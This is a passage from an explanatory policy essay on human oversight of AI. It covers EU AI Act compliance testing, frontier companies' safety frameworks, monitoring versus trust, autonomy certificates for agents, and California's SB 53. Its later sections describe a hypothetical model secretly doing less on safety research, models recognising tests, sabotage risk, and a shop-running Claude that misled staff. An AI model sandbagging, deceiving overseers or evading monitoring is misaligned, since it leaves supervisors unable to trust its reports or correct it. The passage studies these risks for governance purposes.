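Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but want to repair oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions to allow for overseers sometimes failing, through collective decisions, limited mandates and accountability. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an effective overseer needs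 power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The exams advisory group lacked the power to change the outcome, so its failure is weak evidence about overseers who have that power.

Green wrote about governments, and democratic review may suit a welfare agency better than a care-home company choosing hiring software. But his demand for evidence doesn't depend on democratic review, and it applies equally to private employers. The Act partly meets that demand, since a provider cannot substitute a human reviewer for the required accuracy. It is less clear how much proof the provider needs that the reviewer will catch errors.

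### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

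The care-home company could pass the checklist even if its recruiter never reversed a rejection. To test her, it might give her 100 applications from qualified people whom the software rejected, mixed in with ordinary rejections. If she reversed 60 of those 100 rejections, her true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 69%. The company needed 73%, so its case for relying on her would fail.

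AESIA recommends a similar test, a "forced error mode" that checks whether users trust the system too much. Its guide also advises organisations to assess what people learned in training. The guide is not binding, and the 2026 amendment sets no such standard for staff in general. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the revised duty to support AI literacy does not require companies to guarantee "any specific level" of literacy in any individual.

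Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. It can also be hard to agree on what counts as an error, because the company may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have been a good carer, and different definitions of fairness can conflict.

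A lack of concrete standards also causes problems. Small businesses may avoid useful AI because they cannot tell whether they comply, while other companies may defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still miss an incompetent reviewer. It would be safer to require the test whenever a provider relies on human review to make a risk acceptable, as US nuclear regulators do for operators' actions. Providers whose systems are accurate enough without much human help could use the cheaper checklist.

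### Missing standards and later deadlines

Technical standards were supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something a provider could test. A system that conforms to an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. The first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still in development.

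The delay was one reason for the 2026 amendment, which entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to hiring, credit and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. If the care-home company's software is already in use, this gives the company an incentive not to redesign it. Retraining the software to treat career breaks fairly might count as a significant change and trigger all the requirements. Adding a recruiter and leaving the software unchanged probably would not, even though the Act's order of risk controls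 puts redesign first.

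## Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks

Most of the approvals described so far, including those under the AI Act, depend on whether a system is good enough at its task. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, also publish safety frameworks that set out when they will develop or release a model. Under these frameworks, the companies test for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, they decide which safeguards it must have. A model can therefore pass these tests easily even if it can't work out a seasonal worker's income, but it may fail if it has an expert's knowledge of viruses.

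The frameworks therefore contain few minimum competencies. They set ceilings, and safeguards compensate for too much ability instead of too little.

### What each company requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
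- It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- It can automate the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans for each threshold regardless of what its competitors do. For weapons, these plans include classifiers (separate AI programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may use the model without classifiers, and protection against theft. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to adopting them on its own.

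GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that earlier versions of Anthropic's framework went further, committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

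That is a reasonable argument for one company, but if every company makes it, as each can, none will stop. Anthropic has added some limits. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The condition about rivals may seldom be met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely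 more than a few months apart".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it. The 2025 text covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

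*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 text for not specifying a level of assurance in its sections on safeguards. Without one, "sufficiently" could mean that safeguards stop 90% of attempts or 99.99%.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company's internal councils must find its safety case adequate before the model's general release.

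| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known weapons, new weapons, sabotage, automated research | High and Critical, in three fields | Critical levels for misuse, AI research and loss of human control |
| What lets a model proceed | A judgement that benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | An adequate safety case |
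| Condition that no safeguard can lift | None | None | None |
| Who can accept the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Chief executive or a delegate, whom a board committee can overrule | Internal councils |
| Effect of rivals | Industry recommendations bind Anthropic only in some competitive situations | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

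OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI may follow a careless competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

### A danger Anthropic could not rule out

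In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and it could no longer do this for Opus 4 on the weapons threshold.

In a test of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but could not clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the safeguards before finishing its assessment.

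The safeguards combined classifiers, which blocked a narrow range of answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with security controls that made the model harder to steal. In tests Anthropic had published that January, an earlier set of classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Those classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, a higher catch rate than people achieved in the experiments on human review. But attackers change their methods in response to a classifier, unlike the payslips a caseworker checks, which stay the same, so Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses and watches for new kinds of attack.

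With this decision, Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, as EASA did when airlines wanted one pilot in the cockpit. If Opus 4 was harmless, the safeguards wasted some computing power and caused a few needless refusals, whereas waiting for proof that it was dangerous might have meant getting that proof from an attack.

Anthropic also relaxed one part of the ASL-3 standard on 14 May, eight days before applying it. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came more from large numbers of users getting unguarded answers than from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but a company that amends a standard just before having to meet it can expect outsiders to be suspicious.

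OpenAI went through a similar sequence with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards rather than a permanent ban on release.

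### Crossing the threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to test for than knowledge of weapons. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If models would otherwise improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

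On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the finding rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. A few days earlier, the evaluation organisation METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, which had access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

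Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this point include collecting records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for problems, and having outsiders review its risk reports. Separately, Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model for research on making future models more capable. Both delays slow Anthropic down in a close race, but they are voluntary, and it may decide differently next time.

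### Three grounds for approval

A company can give three kinds of reason for releasing a model despite the risk of catastrophe. The model may be unable to cause the harm. Safeguards may stop the harm if the model or a user attempts it. Or the model may be trustworthy, meaning it would not attempt the harm even if it could succeed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the danger that a model might act against its developers. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

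When the arguments are combined, strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. Suppose an approver puts the chance that a model could carry out serious sabotage at 20%, the chance that it would try at 5%, and the chance that safeguards would fail at 30%. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.3%. Now suppose a more capable successor weakens two of the arguments, raising the first figure to 80% and the chance of failed safeguards to 60%. The risk becomes 2.4%, eight times as high, although the successor is no more likely to attempt sabotage.

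By the same calculation, if the approver did not trust the model and assumed that it could cause the harm and would try, safeguards such as monitoring would have to stop 99.7% of attempts to keep the risk at 0.3%.

### Can monitoring replace trust?

Unlike human reviewers, automated monitors can read everything, so a company can set the review share at 100% without hiring thousands of people, though it still has to pay for the computing. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would expand monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

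Monitoring is well suited to catching misuse by outsiders, because a classifier can examine a request that the model had no part in writing, such as a question about how to make a nerve agent. If the model itself may be the danger, the monitor has to rely largely on what the model produces, including its actions, reports and written reasoning.

Reduced effort is especially hard to detect. Suppose a company asks a model to write tests that would expose dishonest models, and the model secretly does less than it could. It might complete, say, 30% of these tasks but 45% of equally hard tasks unrelated to safety.

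A monitor can look for a forbidden action, such as copying a secret file, but here the model didn't do work it could have done. Failure is also normal, since the model leaves 55% of the other tasks incomplete. A supervisor who saw only the safety tasks could reasonably think they were hard. Comparing the two sets of tasks shows the average gap, but not which tasks the model really couldn't do.

If the model openly refused the work, the company could reconsider the task or give it to someone else. The model's failure to disclose its reluctance is therefore more of a problem than the reluctance itself.

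Google DeepMind's framework suggests that automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning may be enough at first, but that a company may need other measures once a model can reason effectively in ways people cannot monitor. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

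In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" by safeguards if a model's misalignment is already known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and affects everything the model does.

Supporters of monitoring can answer that the evidence for trusting a model is weak too. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. Monitoring produces evidence from real use. That is a good reason to monitor even a model that seems trustworthy, but it does not make monitoring sufficient. Monitoring can replace trust when a harmful act is visible and someone can stop or reverse it in time, but it is a poor substitute when a company needs the model's best effort on work that is hard to check, as safety research often is.

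### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), propose that an independent body issue each AI agent an "autonomy certificate", which would set the greatest independence it may have with particular tools in a particular setting. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, summarise the five levels on which the idea rests:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work, and the agent carries out specific subtasks.
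2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user confirms the direction of a plan that the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user signs off consequential actions.
5. As an observer, the user watches and can intervene.

Feng and colleagues suggest choosing a level by measuring the least help an agent needs to reach a set standard. For example, an agent that processes building permits might have to get 95% of cases right. If it got 82% right in a trial with an observer, 91% with an approver and 96% with a consultant, its certificate would allow it to work at the consultant level but no higher. This rule is compensatory because a weaker agent can qualify with more help. It is only as reliable as the help in the trial, and people catch fewer errors than most such arrangements assume.

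An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to the damage it could do. Safin and Balta treat reach separately from autonomy, with agents ranging from those that only read supplied text to those that make payments or final entries in official records. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries may be safe with only an observer, but may not be if it can also file contracts. A certificate therefore needs to limit the agent's tools as well as specify a level of supervision, and adding a tool should prompt a new assessment.

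Scientists, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 considered letting agents earn autonomy by performing well, much as Utah's renewal software is meant to do. This works for frequent, modest errors. After 10,000 permits without a serious mistake, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes was below about three in 10,000. The same record would provide little reassurance about sabotage, because even one incident might be unacceptable and an agent could behave well until it had more access.

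### What a supervisor needs from an agent

Certificates and monitoring both depend on supervisors being able to find out what an agent is doing and act on it. Reporting honestly, stopping when told, and escalating cases beyond the agent's competence are therefore candidates for minimum competencies. If an agent falsely reports that it has checked a permit, its supervisor has less reason to look, whereas weakness at drafting permits creates more work for the supervisor.

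An early experiment shows why these abilities can't be taken for granted. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to contact company security when told that it was a computer program. It misled staff and failed to recognise its own limits. A later version had better oversight tools, including a second agent as its chief executive. These compensated for the weakness in Anthropic's offices, where Claude did much better, but not at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

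The main objection to making these abilities compulsory is that outside controls can supply some of them, as an off switch does for a lathe. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes "a separate check" before the company's Dots personal agents act.

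| Ability | What an outside control can supply | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when told | Cut off its computing power or access | Leave unfinished work in a safe state, and not resist the control |
| Escalation | Pause at fixed points, whatever the agent's confidence | Recognise unexpected trouble between those points |
| Honest reporting | Record its actions and rerun its tests | Disclose doubts, guesses, omissions and reduced effort |

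The ability to stop is the easiest competency to supply from outside the agent, though speed matters. If a halt takes 35 seconds to take effect, an agent that makes one payment a second could make 35 more. The halt might also come after a payment is sent but before it is recorded, so that a colleague pays again. A reliable switch could be enough for an agent whose actions are slow and reversible. A faster agent also needs limits on what it can do before anyone reaches the switch.

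Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of escalation, a pause that the agent chooses and a checkpoint that it can't skip. A checkpoint before every final permit protects against an overconfident agent. But whoever designs the checkpoints has to know in advance where trouble will arise, and more checkpoints mean more work for the reviewer. An agent can also prepare changes as drafts for a person to commit, which leaves time to correct a case the agent should have escalated.

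Honest reporting is the strongest candidate for a fixed minimum. A supervisor can use a log to prove that an agent never opened a file it claims to have read, but can't tell from the log that the agent guessed at an ambiguous rule or stopped trying early. When such facts leave no trace, the supervisor depends on the agent to disclose them.

An approver could test honest reporting by planting obstacles. If the permit agent received 300 files, each missing a document it needed, and reported the gap every time, the approver could be 95% confident that the agent would hide fewer than about 1% of similar gaps. If the agent hid even a few, high scores for drafting should not compensate. The test would still provide little evidence about other kinds of gaps, or about an agent that recognises planted files. Honest reporting may therefore be the minimum competency that supervisors need most, and also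 the hardest for approvers to verify.

### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary practices mandatory. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds and what safeguards it applies, but the law lets the company choose them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

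SB 53 therefore requires a company to keep its commitments without specifying what they must be, and the binding commitments may not be in the company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. A company that broke only its voluntary policy might not have broken SB 53, though the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

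SB 53 comes closest to a rule on honest reporting in its list of critical safety incidents, which companies must report to the state, usually within 15 days. The list includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Poor work on safety research might not meet that description. Even if it did, SB 53 does not itself bar the model from use.

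The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, and offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not to proceed when a model exceeds it. They must cover risks from weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

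In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that US law go further, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on how quickly AI may improve itself. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, with states free to be stricter in most areas. If Congress passed such limits without an exception based on competitors' conduct, a company could no longer justify relaxing its safeguards by pointing to a careless competitor.
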